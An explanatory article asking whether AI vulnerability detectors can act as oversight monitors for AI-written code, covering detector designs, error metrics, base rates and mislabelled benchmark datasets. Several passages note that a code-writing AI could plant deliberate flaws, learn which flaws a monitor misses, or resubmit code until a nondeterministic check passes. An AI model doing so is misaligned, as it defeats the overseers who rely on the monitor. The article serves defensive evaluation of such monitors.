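# Can AI vulnerability detectors be trusted as security oversight tools?

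## What AI vulnerability detectors are and how they came to be used for oversight

An AI vulnerability detector is an AI system that reads a program's source code and reports vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use to break the program's security. Older tools called static analysers have long done a similar job, using rules written by people to find flaws without running the program. Machine learning detectors learn from examples instead. The early ones were small classifiers that judged a single function, a named block of code that does one task. The most recent are agents, which are language models that can search a whole project, use tools and run code over many steps.

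Developers wanted vulnerability detectors because programmers make mistakes and human reviewers miss some of them. Language models now write a great deal of code, which has given detectors another use. A company that cannot read everything its models write can run a detector on the code before it goes into the finished product, and take a clean result as some assurance that the code is safe. Whether a clean result justifies that assurance depends on how often the detector is wrong, and on whether it tends to miss vulnerabilities or to flag safe code.

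### A vulnerable function and its repair

The function below, in the programming language C, copies a name into a buffer, a fixed stretch of memory with room for 32 bytes.

```c
int save_name(const char *src, size_t len)
{
    char buf[32];
    memcpy(buf, src, len);
    return store(buf, len);
}
```

The `memcpy` line copies `len` bytes into `buf`, and nothing compares `len` with 32. A 20-byte name does no harm. With a 400-byte name, the last 368 bytes land in whatever memory lies past the end of the buffer. That memory often holds the address to which the program will jump when the function ends, so a person who chooses the 400 bytes may also be able to choose what the computer runs next. The repair takes two lines:

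```c
int save_name(const char *src, size_t len)
{
    char buf[32];
    if (len > sizeof(buf))
        return -1;
    memcpy(buf, src, len);
    return store(buf, len);
}
```

This function is invented, but Johnston (2026), in *rpcsec_gss*, fixed a similar mistake in the FreeBSD operating system. The FreeBSD function copied an incoming message into a buffer without checking that it fitted. Part of the message could be up to 400 bytes long, and an attacker could use the overflow to run code on the machine remotely without logging in. Johnston's fix, like the one above, adds a length check before the copy.

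A commit is a recorded change to a project, and a fixing commit is one that repairs a vulnerability. Fixing commits are important for testing detectors because each one supplies two nearly identical versions of the code, one with the flaw and one without it.

The FreeBSD flaw also has a public record, CVE-2026-4747. A CVE is a record of one particular vulnerability, while a CWE is a category of weakness that many CVEs can share. *CVE-2026-4747 (GCVE-0-2026-4747)*, a copy of the record from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident centre, lists the flaw under CWE-121, "stack-based buffer overflow". The stack is the region of memory where a program keeps the working data of its functions. The invented `save_name` also belongs to CWE-121, but it has no CVE because no product contains it.

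A flaw's category is a poor guide to the harm it can do. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-GSDN3H7W · opensc* describes an unchecked `memcpy` into a 32-byte stack buffer in OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The code matches `save_name` almost line for line, yet Anthropic's model Claude, an outside security firm and the project's maintainer all rated the flaw as low in severity. Much of the difference from the FreeBSD flaw probably lies in where the bytes come from. OpenSC was copying profile data, while FreeBSD was copying a message that a stranger could send over a network. A reader can't tell from the copying line alone which situation a program is in.

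### Four kinds of detector

A trained function classifier reads the text of one function and labels it vulnerable or not vulnerable, usually with a probability. Researchers typically build one by taking a model already trained on large amounts of code and training it further on functions with known labels. *SAGE* (2026) cites CodeBERT and LineVul as advances in this approach. This approach has dominated the research. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection, published in leading software engineering and security venues between 2020 and 2024, and found that 88% posed the problem as a yes-or-no question about a single function. Given `save_name`, such a classifier returns a label, normally without a reason, and cannot check whether the rest of the program ever passes a length above 32.

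A prompted language model can do the same task without special training. The user supplies the function and a question, and the model returns a verdict in words, often with an explanation. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, required the verdict on the first line, followed by a short justification. They queried the model three times about each function and took the majority answer, since a language model's output varies from run to run. Prompted models and trained classifiers overlap. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) describes further training two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a language model for code, and in its baseline tests the model receives one function body and answers only yes or no.

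Other designs combine a language model with a static analyser. Many static analysers follow data from a "source", where untrusted input enters the program, to a "sink", an operation that is dangerous if the input is bad. The `memcpy` in `save_name` is a sink. CodeQL, a widely used analyser, treats code as a database and runs queries over it to find these paths. Somebody has to tell the analyser which functions are sources and sinks, and every project has functions of its own that no general list covers. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, compared several tools that use a language model for part of the analysis. In IRIS, the model infers what the functions in a project's libraries do, and CodeQL traces the data. In KNighter, the model writes new rules for a conventional analyser to apply. In RepoAudit, by contrast, people define the sources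 and sinks beforehand, and language models trace the data from function to function, then recheck each suspicious path before reporting it. All of these tools analyse a whole project and produce a list of warnings. A good warning about `save_name` would identify both the place where the length enters the program and the line where it does the damage.

Agents have the most freedom. An agent takes in a project, an instruction and a set of tools, and decides which files to open. Li and colleagues also tried OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which are general programming agents, as detectors. To check `save_name`, an agent can search for every place that calls it and see whether any caller limits the length. If the project will build, the agent can also run it on a 400-byte input. The agent produces a written report and, at best, an input that crashes the program. Such an input is much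 better evidence than a verdict because a sceptical maintainer can rerun it. Not every report includes one; Anthropic's report on OpenSC is based on reading the code and has no input that triggers the overflow. Vulnerability detection is already a main use of security agents, and is a task in 32% of the papers that the survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) covers.

These systems receive such different input that a published score for a function classifier is weak evidence of how well an agent performs, even if both use the same language model.

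### How to count a detector's errors

Suppose that a detector examines 1,000 functions, of which 100 are in fact vulnerable. The numbers here are made up for the purpose.

| | Detector flags | Detector clears | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vulnerable functions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound functions | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The 80 correct flags are true positives, and the 90 mistaken flags are false positives. The 20 vulnerable functions that the detector cleared are false negatives, or misses, and the 810 sound functions it cleared are true negatives. The usual measures are all calculated from these four counts.

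| Measure | What it is | Here |
|---|---|---:|
| Recall | Share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags | 80/100 = 80% |
| Miss rate | Share of vulnerable functions that it clears | 20/100 = 20% |
| False positive rate | Share of sound functions that it flags | 90/900 = 10% |
| Precision | Share of its flags that are right | 80/170 = 47% |
| False discovery rate | Share of its flags that are wrong | 90/170 = 53% |
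| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.59 |

The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the false discovery rate. The same 90 mistakes give a false positive rate of 10%, which is the share of sound functions that were flagged, and a false discovery rate of 53%, which is the share of flags that were wrong. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 10% for a tool whose flags are wrong more often than they are right.

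Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of the code under review that is vulnerable. In the table, the base rate is 10%. If only 10 of the 1,000 functions were vulnerable, the same detector would flag 8 of them, along with 99 of the 990 sound functions. Precision would fall from 47% to about 7%, and F1 from 0.59 to 0.14. A precision figure is therefore of little use to a buyer who does not know the base rate at which it was measured.

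F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is the most common single score in this field. It is high only when both are high. It weights the two equally, which may not suit the buyer, and does not include the 810 true negatives.

An agent that scans a whole project reports only the flaws it believes it has found. There is no agreed count of the sound items it "cleared", so a false positive rate has no obvious denominator. Evaluators of such tools therefore tend to use the false discovery rate, which is the share of reported flaws that are false alarms, and to measure recall only against a list of known vulnerabilities. Li and colleagues split their study this way, using 265 known vulnerabilities to measure recall and 24 working projects or modules to measure false alarms.

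### Why detectors became a check on AI

Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributions at Anthropic in September 2026, according to the company's share prospectus. The prospectus also states that engineers added, on average, more than 45 times as much code per day in the three months to the end of September as in 2024. Lines of code are a reasonable measure of how much there is to read, though a crude measure of useful work. If an engineer in 2024 needed an hour to read a day's worth of their own new code carefully, a day's worth would now take more than 45 hours.

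So something other than a person has to do much of that reading, and the obvious candidate is another AI system. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's automated code reviewer as a monitor on a model's output and one of several layers of defence. The paper acknowledges that AI-written code may introduce severe vulnerabilities, by accident or on purpose, and states, "We cannot assume that code-generating systems are trustworthy or correct." In a talk of the same title, Trębacz says that people's ability to verify code has to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it, and that otherwise nobody has reliable control.

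Oversight differs from ordinary quality control because the flaws may be deliberate. A tool that catches half of a programmer's honest mistakes is worth having, but it is a much weaker safeguard against an author, human or machine, who can learn which flaws it misses and use those.

### Low test scores and thousands of reported flaws

The evidence on whether detectors are good enough for this appears to conflict. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on pairs of functions like the two versions of `save_name`. To get a pair right, a model had to flag the vulnerable version and clear the repaired one. Across six collections of pairs, the models got between 6% and 25% right, while tossing a coin for each function would get 25%.

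Meanwhile, Anthropic had used Claude models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities, and by 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 in 680 projects, including the FreeBSD overflow that Johnston repaired. Maintainers had patched 629 of them. Scores have also risen quickly on benchmarks closer to this work. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models went from finding under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Even the 629 patched flaws would be hard to explain if the technology could not distinguish a vulnerable function from its repaired version.

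Both results can be true because they come from different tasks. The paired test supplies one function at a time and counts every false alarm on repaired code. Anthropic's search covered whole projects, and outside firms removed some of the false reports before maintainers received them. A count of the flaws found also leaves out the number that the models missed, which is what an overseer most needs to know. The models were related but not identical, and some of the test's labels may be wrong. If the low scores come mostly from bad labels and missing context, detectors are better than their test results suggest. But if the field results are mostly due to the size of the search and the people who sorted the reports, a detector working alone could still miss a large share of the dangerous code it reads.

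## Decide what job the detector will do and what its errors cost

A detector that misses one vulnerability in five is a good tool for a security researcher who would otherwise have no help choosing which files to read first, but a company that ships whatever the detector clears will send those missed vulnerabilities to its customers. A buyer should therefore decide what job the detector will do before comparing scores. There are four main jobs, each relying on the detector more than the one before.

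### From search aid to only reader

An expert who hunts for vulnerabilities can use a detector as a search aid. False alarms do most of the harm here because the expert has to spend time ruling them out, while a miss leaves the expert no worse off than before. The detector's yes-or-no verdicts don't need to be good if it ranks the right code near the top of its list. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scores verdicts and rankings separately for models that assess each commit as a developer submits it. Its ranking scores measure how well a model finds vulnerable commits when developers can inspect only a limited amount.

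In many teams a person reviews every change, and a detector can provide a second review. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) offers some evidence that this can work. It tested CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that criticises code. Contractors who used the model wrote fuller critiques than contractors working alone, and reported fewer imaginary problems than the model did on its own.

A reviewer who has a detector may stop reading carefully. Suppose the reviewer alone would miss 40 of 100 vulnerabilities, the detector would miss 50, and the two sets of misses are unrelated. Together they would miss 20. But if the reviewer approves whatever the detector clears without checking it, they would miss at least 50, more than the 40 the reviewer would miss alone.

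A merge gate is a check that a change must pass before it joins the project. A false alarm blocks sound code until somebody overrides it, which gives the author reason to complain. A missed flaw enters the project without complaint unless another review catches it. Retries make misses more likely when the detector's verdict varies from run to run. If it flags a certain flaw 80% of the time, an author who submits the same code up to five times has a 67% chance of getting it through.

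Finally, the detector may be the only reader of the code, in which case the first person to notice a miss may be an attacker. False alarms matter less, and may take little effort to handle if an AI author can rewrite whatever the detector flags. But the number of misses grows with the amount of code. Tran and colleagues cite about one billion commits on GitHub, the code-hosting site, in 2025 and 275 million a week by early April 2026, a rate of about 14 billion a year. If the base rate and the miss rate stay the same, 14 times as many vulnerabilities would get through with 14 times as many commits.

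The jobs call for different numbers, and a clean result has different consequences in each.

| Job | Number to ask for | What follows from "no findings" |
|---|---|---|
| Search aid | Precision among the reports the expert has time to read | The expert looks elsewhere |
| Second reader | Miss rate of the person and the detector together | The human review has to stand on its own |
| Merge gate | Miss rate at a false positive rate the team can bear | The change goes in |
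| Only reader | Miss rate, above all for serious flaws | The code ships |

### What a flag is worth when vulnerabilities are rare

If a detector with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate scans 10,000 changes, 100 of which are vulnerable, it flags 80 of the vulnerable changes and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only 80 of its 575 flags are correct, so its precision is about 14%, and it misses 20 vulnerable changes.

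If the false positive rate drops to 0.5% and recall stays the same, false alarms fall to about 50 and precision rises to about 62%. The detector is then far better for whoever reads the flags, but it still misses the same 20 vulnerable changes.

The general formula, with *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate, is

precision = *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

It is easier to use as odds. The odds that a flag is right are the odds that a given change is vulnerable, multiplied by *r*/*f*. In the first example *r*/*f* is 16, so odds of 1 to 99 become 16 to 99, which is the same 14%.

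Real base rates vary widely. For *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction*, Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) collected over a million commits from two open-source projects. In the Linux kernel, 4,614 of 993,704 commits introduced a known vulnerability, or about 0.46%. In FFmpeg, which handles video and audio, 5,101 of 88,178 did, or about 5.8%. They had to count all remaining commits as safe, so the true rates are probably higher. The table shows how the same detector, with 80% recall, would perform on 10,000 changes at several base rates.

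| Base rate | Vulnerable changes | Missed | Precision at 5% false positive rate | Precision at 0.5% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% (invented) | 10 | 2 | 2% | 14% |
| 0.46% (Linux) | 46 | 9 | 7% | 43% |
| 1% (the example) | 100 | 20 | 14% | 62% |
| 5.8% (FFmpeg) | 578 | 116 | 50% | 91% |

A detector whose flags are right half the time on FFmpeg could be right one time in 14 on Linux without getting any worse at detecting vulnerabilities.

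Nguyen and colleagues also tested how existing models perform at realistic base rates. Earlier studies had used only commits that introduced or fixed a vulnerability, in roughly equal numbers. On a Linux test of that kind, the models' average area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all possible cutoffs, was 0.805. When the test included all the other commits, it was 0.016. Much of that drop is due to the lower base rate, since a random ranking would score only about 0.006 on the second test. But the models also got worse at distinguishing vulnerable commits from safe ones. The chance that a model scored a random vulnerable commit above a random safe one, which does not depend on the base rate, fell from 85% to 64%.

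A buyer should also check whether the false positive rate is per function or per change. Many published rates are per function, while a merge gate judges whole changes. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of sound functions and its errors are independent, a change that touches ten sound functions has about a 5% chance of raising at least one false alarm, which makes the better detector in the example the worse one.

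### Why accuracy and F1 mislead

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) points out that when one sample in 100 is vulnerable, a model that clears everything is 99% accurate. The first detector above finds 80 of the 100 vulnerable changes but is only about 95% accurate, so it scores lower than a model that finds none.

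This happens with real models too. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu et al., 2024) introduced PrimeVul, a large collection of labelled C and C++ functions. Its test set has 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 sound ones, so a detector that cleared every function would be 97.3% accurate. The five language models trained on PrimeVul for the paper were all less accurate than that.

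F1 is better because a model that clears everything scores zero. *Direction for Detection* (2024), a survey, found F1 in 68 of 87 articles. But F1 combines misses and false alarms into one number, so a buyer can't tell from it how many of each there were. When the false positive rate in the example drops from 5% to 0.5%, F1 rises from 0.24 to 0.70, although the detector still lets 20 of the 100 vulnerable changes through. A third detector that found only 55 of them, with 3 false alarms, would also have an F1 of 0.70 but would let 45 through.

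F1 also depends heavily on the mix of vulnerable and sound functions in the test. *AEGIS* (2026) gives the example of a PrimeVul test with 435 vulnerable functions and 435 repaired ones, where flagging every function yields an F1 of 0.67 and a false positive rate of 100%. Cichoń and Dmitruk argue that a function-level score can reflect how often a model flags code more than how well it tells vulnerable code from sound code. In their analysis, 37 of 68 models had results on pairs that were compatible with flagging at random, and those models flagged anywhere from 3% to 100% of functions.

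This makes published F1 scores hard to compare even when they come from the same dataset. *TREAT* (2025) reports an F1 of 73.7% and an accuracy of 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 on PrimeVul. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025) reports a best F1 of 20.69% on PrimeVul, where random guessing would score about 4%. Most of this gap could come from a difference in the share of tested functions that were vulnerable. The two *TREAT* figures can only occur together if that share was at least 43%, compared with under 3% in the full PrimeVul test set.

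### The Vulnerability Detection Score

Ding and colleagues proposed a measure that fits the merge gate much better. The Vulnerability Detection Score, or VD-S, is the miss rate when the false positive rate is no higher than a fixed limit, which they set at 0.5%. A lower score is better. To calculate it, an evaluator chooses a cutoff for the detector's numerical scores that flags at most 0.5% of the sound functions, then calculates the share of vulnerable functions that score below it. On the PrimeVul test set, the limit allows 126 false alarms.

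The first VD-S scores were very poor, ranging from 88.78% to 91.51% for the five models trained on PrimeVul. Even the best of them, CodeBERT, found only 78 of the 695 vulnerable functions. On an older dataset called BigVul, CodeBERT's accuracy of 95.57% and F1 of 62.88% had looked respectable, but its VD-S was 81.77%.

A buyer who compares models by F1 instead of VD-S can also pick the worse gate. On BigVul, StarCoder2 had a slightly higher F1 than CodeGen2.5 (68.26% against 67.30%), but at the 0.5% false-positive limit it missed 69% of the vulnerable functions, while CodeGen2.5 missed 62%. Ding and colleagues also tried a training method meant to push the model's internal representations of vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions further apart. F1 rose from 21.43% to 24.46%, but VD-S got slightly worse.

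These 2024 results come from models that are small by current standards, and there are few later scores to compare them with. *From Generalist to Specialist* (2024) adopts VD-S and stresses that users can change the limit to suit the application, but later tests of language models have tended to report other measures. *VulAgent* (2025), a system in which several language model agents propose and check possible flaws, had a false positive rate of 19.95% on PrimeVul with the most cautious model tried. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) found false positive rates of 15% to 46% for general-purpose frontier models on single functions, and 9.7% for the specialised model it favours.

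None of these comes near the 0.5% limit. The comparison is a little unfair to *VulAgent*, because its test includes repaired versions of vulnerable functions, which are probably harder to recognize as safe than ordinary code. An evaluator also can't tell from a high false positive rate what the miss rate would be at a stricter setting. Measuring that requires a detector that gives a graded score rather than a plain yes or no.

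The 0.5% limit on false positives is a judgement about how many false alarms developers will tolerate, and it suits some jobs better than others. An expert with a week to search one project might accept a 5% false positive rate. When the detector is the only reviewer and the AI that wrote the code handles its flags, 20% might be acceptable if it reduced the miss rate enough.

### Developers' patience costs recall

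The evidence that false alarms put developers off is fairly consistent, though much of it is self-reported. Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, interviewed 20 developers. All of them thought the tools were worthwhile, but false alarms were among the main obstacles to using them. Christakis and Bird (2016), in *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, surveyed 375 developers at Microsoft and asked what share of wrong results they would accept from a tool. This share is the false discovery rate, although the paper calls it a false positive rate. Ninety percent would accept 5%, 47% would accept 15%, and 24% would accept 20%.

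Christakis and Bird's data only partly support their conclusion that high false positive rates lead to disuse. Just 9% of the developers had used an analyser and then stopped, and they mainly said this was because their team or policy had changed or they hadn't found a tool that suited them. Developers were also split over which error was worse, with 49.3% preferring fewer false alarms even if the tool missed real issues, and 50.7% preferring to catch more real issues even if the tool raised more false alarms.

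Google's experience is stronger evidence because it concerns what developers did. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes three failed attempts to bring in FindBugs, an analyser for the Java language. In one week in 2009, engineers reviewed 3,954 of its warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% and fixed only 16%. Google later showed the warnings during code review, but stopped in 2011, partly because false alarms had made developers lose confidence in the tool.

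Google now allows different error rates for different jobs. A check that comments during code review may have up to 10% "effective false positives", which are warnings that lead to no positive action by the developer. A check that stops the program from building may have none. In a later book chapter, Google puts the overall rate for its code-review checks at just under 5%. This definition of a false positive is sensible for keeping developers happy but awkward for security, because it includes a warning about a real vulnerability that the developer ignores after finding it confusing.

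These standards would be hard for a vulnerability detector to meet. On whole projects, the lowest overall false discovery rates that Li and colleagues measured were about 9% for C and C++ and 32% for Java. In the example with 100 vulnerable changes in 10,000, both detectors fall far short, with 86% and 38% of their flags wrong. To cut the share of wrong flags to 10% while still finding 80 vulnerable changes, a detector could raise only about nine false alarms on the 9,900 sound changes, a false positive rate of 0.09%.

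A better model can reduce both kinds of error. With a given model, the usual way to reduce false alarms is to raise the cutoff, but this also makes the model miss some real vulnerabilities it would otherwise have caught. CodeBERT's accuracy and F1 on PrimeVul imply that at its ordinary cutoff it found about 15% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged about 0.9% of the others. When false alarms were limited to 0.5%, it found 11% of the vulnerable functions.

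OpenAI made this trade on purpose. Trębacz and colleagues write that they accepted somewhat lower recall in the company's code reviewer in return for fewer false alarms and more trust from developers. Their reasoning is that developers will bypass a noisy check, and a check that everyone bypasses protects nothing. They want the reviewer to favour findings for which this quantity is large:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

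Setting the expected net benefit of showing a finding to zero gives the lowest confidence at which it is worth showing. Suppose that checking a finding takes half an hour, and that the patience lost to a false alarm is equivalent to another half hour. If a true finding saves four hours of debugging, the detector should report only findings it is at least 22% sure of. If a true finding prevents a break-in that would take 500 hours to deal with, the threshold falls to 0.2%. The formula is sound, but the threshold depends almost entirely on whether the benefit includes preventing harm to people outside the team.

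Trębacz and colleagues treat the automated checks they use while training code-writing models as a separate problem, where they want to catch as many mistakes as possible and accept oversensitive checks. An overseer who relies on a detector alone to read the code is closer to that situation than to that of a developer reading review comments, so the reviewer that developers like best may be the wrong one for oversight.

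### How much a clean result lowers the risk

In the main example, one change in 100 is vulnerable. The detector with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate clears 9,425 changes, of which 20 are vulnerable. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a change is vulnerable from one in 100 to about one in 470, though 20 vulnerable changes may still be too many.

A detector with CodeBERT's performance at the 0.5% limit would find 11 of the 100 vulnerable changes, if that performance carries over from functions to changes. About one in 112 of the changes it clears would be vulnerable, which is hardly better than no check at all. Yet its vendor could truthfully say that 99.1% of the changes it clears are sound.

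A review that reports no flaws matters little when the detector is only a search aid, because nobody acts on that result, but it matters a great deal when the detector decides whether code can be merged. Trębacz and colleagues themselves warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. If the reviewer is tuned for few false alarms, a clean review may mean only that the model detected a possible flaw with too little confidence to report it.

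One remedy is to use two settings. A company could show developers a short list of findings and send a longer one to a security team. Trębacz and colleagues found that instructions could make their reviewer report only the most critical problems, as many findings as possible, or something in between. In the main example, the long list would have 575 entries. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take about 290 hours and find 80 vulnerable changes, while both lists would miss the other 20.

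## Check whether the test's labels are right

Recall, precision and the Vulnerability Detection Score all depend on knowing which functions in the test are vulnerable. In the large datasets, a script usually assigned these labels by working backwards from repairs, and nobody examined the functions themselves. Audits of BigVul, one of the two datasets researchers use most, have found that only 25% to 54% of its "vulnerable" labels are right.

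### How a repair becomes a label

*Beyond the Diff* (Ouchebara and Dupont, 2026) describes how most datasets of real vulnerabilities are built. A script follows links from CVE records to the commits that fixed the vulnerabilities and lists the functions each commit changed. It labels the earlier version of each function as vulnerable and the repaired version as not vulnerable. Unchanged functions in the same files are usually labeled not vulnerable too.

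The recipe works on `save_name` because the repair changed only the flawed function. But suppose the maintainer had also given `save_name` a new argument for reporting errors. Every function that calls it would have needed a matching edit, as would its tests. If the commit changed six callers and two tests, the script would record nine vulnerable functions instead of one.

*VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives an example from zstd, a data compression library. The commit listed as the fix for CVE-2019-11922 changed four functions, and BigVul labels the earlier versions of all four as vulnerable. The commit added a missing check on the size of the output buffer to one function, and only lines that print debugging messages to the other three.

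Risse and colleagues examined why 146 labels in three datasets were wrong. In 71 cases, the function had changed only to work with the real fix, as the callers of `save_name` would. In 34, the edit was unrelated to the flaw, such as a change of spacing or a new comment. In the remaining 41, the mistake was in the choice of commit. Most of those came from Devign, whose makers found commits by searching commit messages for security-related words.

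### What the audits found

*Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) examined 70 randomly chosen "vulnerable" labels from each of three datasets of real code. Two of the researchers read each function along with its fixing commit and checked whether the changed lines were related to the reported flaw. They judged 20% of the labels wrong in Devign, 46% in BigVul and 71% in D2A.

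The D2A dataset labels a function as vulnerable if a static analyser's warning about it disappears after a commit that looks like a fix. Its labels therefore include errors from both the analyser's false alarms and ambiguous commits. Le (2024), in *Automatic Data Labeling for Software Vulnerability Prediction Models*, found that more than half of D2A's labels were wrong in the two projects studied, OpenSSL and FFmpeg.

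Risse and colleagues checked 100 functions labeled vulnerable from each of BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul, a newer dataset built in much the same way as BigVul. Two security researchers worked independently for more than 150 hours and then settled their disagreements. They confirmed 39 of the labels in BigVul, 47 in Devign and 65 in DiverseVul. Before discussion, they agreed on 82% of the functions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

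The table shows the share of "vulnerable" labels that each audit found to be correct. In the row for Ding and colleagues, the BigVul and DiverseVul figures come from an earlier audit that they cite.

| Audit | BigVul | Devign | DiverseVul | PrimeVul |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Croft and colleagues | 54% | 80% | – | – |
| Ding and colleagues | 25% | 24% | 60% | 86–92% |
| Risse and colleagues | 39% | 47% | 65% | – |
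| Zhang and Chen | 40% | – | 56% | 92% |

The results for Devign range from 24% to 80%, a gap far too wide for sampling error to explain. Much of it probably comes from different definitions of a correct label. Croft and colleagues accepted functions that were relevant to the reported flaw, and also accepted unclear cases, such as the caller of a vulnerable function. Risse and colleagues accepted only the function at fault. They also suggest that the 80% figure includes functions labelled sound, but Croft and colleagues write that they checked only those labelled vulnerable.

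It also isn't always obvious which function is at fault. *On the Effectiveness of Function-Level Vulnerability Detectors for Inter-Procedural Vulnerabilities* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied 769 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. In 24.3% of them, the developers repaired one function but the damage happened in another. A detector that flags the second function has found a real problem, but under the usual labels this is a false alarm.

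A commit labeled as a security fix is more likely to be one if it is linked to a CVE. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (2026), Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues had experts check 200 commits from a merged collection of datasets. Among the commits labeled as fixes, 91% of those with a CVE did fix a vulnerability, compared with 29% of those without one. The second figure rises to 67% if repairs of flaws that no attacker could realistically use are also counted. But a CVE can confirm that a commit was a security fix without identifying the faulty function, so many of BigVul's labels are wrong even though they all trace back to CVEs.

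Researchers have checked the "sound" labels much less. In Ouchebara and Dupont's VulSpot dataset, 93% of the functions labelled sound are ones that the fixing commit did not change, and they may contain undiscovered flaws. Zhang and Chen found that about 10% of 25,807 distinct functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul were also labelled sound.

Vulnerable functions mislabeled as sound matter most when the limit on false alarms is strict. If just 1% of the 25,216 functions labeled sound in the PrimeVul test set were vulnerable, a perfect detector would flag those 252. They would be counted as false alarms, exceeding the Vulnerability Detection Score's limit of 126.

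### Checking labels by running the code

Checking labels by reading is slow, and two careful readers can disagree. Zhang and Chen's method, VulValidate, instead has an AI agent (Claude Opus 5.0 running in Claude Code) try to trigger each flaw. They applied it to all 35,849 "vulnerable" labels in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul.

The agent first finds the commit that fixed the flaw and rebuilds the project as it was just before that commit, using the compilers and libraries of the time. It checks that the function in the dataset matches the original. Then it reads the fix and writes down a theory of the flaw: what an attacker would have to control, where the input enters, and what would count as evidence that the flaw had occurred.

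The agent then attacks the old version by running it on an input and checking how far the input gets. If the input never reaches the function, the agent looks for another way in. If it reaches the function but not the disputed line, the agent changes the values. Many runs use a sanitizer, a tool that watches a running program and reports errors such as writing outside a buffer. Once an attack works, the agent replays it on the repaired version under the same conditions. The agent also has to link the failure to the labelled function, since a caller or a neighbouring function may have caused it.

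In the zstd case, the agent's first attempt caused an overflow in its own test code rather than in the library, so the agent set that result aside. It later found an input and a buffer size that made the old version of zstd write one byte past the end of a 192-byte buffer. The repaired version returned a buffer-too-small error instead. The agent confirmed the label of the function that wrote the byte and overturned the labels of the other three functions. It had run those three in both versions, including the lines that the commit changed, and none of them caused a fault.

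A failed attack is weak evidence that code is safe. A test could run the `memcpy` line in `save_name` a million times with short names without revealing a problem. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports a flaw in FFmpeg that went unnoticed for 16 years although, according to Anthropic, automated tests had run the faulty line five million times. Triggering a flaw may take an unusual value, and even that value may have no visible effect. Without a sanitizer, for example, the zstd overflow didn't crash the program or return an error.

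Zhang and Chen required more than failed attacks before the agent could overturn a label. The agent had to keep full logs of a real run on the complete original function, using an input aimed at the suspected flaw. It had to show that the function and the disputed line had both run, that its tools could have detected that kind of flaw, and how widely it had searched. It also needed a reason from the source code, such as an existing check that already handled the dangerous value. The run had to use the complete function because an extract can leave out the flaw. One BigVul entry, for example, contains only 23 lines of a 129-line function and lacks the faulty part, so it runs without any error.

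| Outcome | BigVul | PrimeVul | DiverseVul | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Confirmed | 40.5% | 92.2% | 55.7% | 57.2% |
| Overturned | 43.4% | 1.5% | 10.6% | 19.0% |
| Attacked but undecided | 13.6% | 6.2% | 32.3% | 22.3% |
| No usable run | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

If the agent's decisions are right, between 19% and 43% of the labels across the three datasets are wrong, depending on how many of the labels it left undecided are wrong. For BigVul, the range is 43% to 60%.

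Two of the paper's authors judged 581 of the same cases without knowing what the agent had concluded. Depending on the dataset, they agreed with 90% to 92% of the labels it confirmed and 93% to 99% of its decisions to overturn a label. This is encouraging, but the reviewers had helped define the criteria, and they relied on evidence the agent had collected, so they might have missed an attack that it should have tried but didn't.

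The other check compared the agent's decisions with labels assigned by people outside the project, and the agreement was modest. Kappa was 0.55 with Risse and colleagues' labels on BigVul, 0.50 with their labels on DiverseVul, and 0.36 with Croft and colleagues' labels on BigVul. The two human teams didn't agree much better with each other, as their kappa was 0.55 on the 70 functions they had both checked.

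In 17 of its 21 disagreements with Risse and colleagues on BigVul, the agent had confirmed the label of a function that they called secure. This is partly because the agent's definition is looser than theirs. It confirms a label if it finds any real defect in the function, even if the defect isn't the one in the CVE or no attacker could reach it. The 57.2% figure therefore probably overestimates how many labelled functions an attacker could exploit.

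### How wrong labels reward the wrong detector

Suppose a test has 100 functions labelled vulnerable and 19 of the labels are wrong, the share that Zhang and Chen overturned. A perfect detector flags the 81 real vulnerabilities and clears the other 19 functions, so its measured recall is 81%. A detector that has learned to flag whatever a security commit is likely to change can score 100% by also flagging the 19 mislabelled functions.

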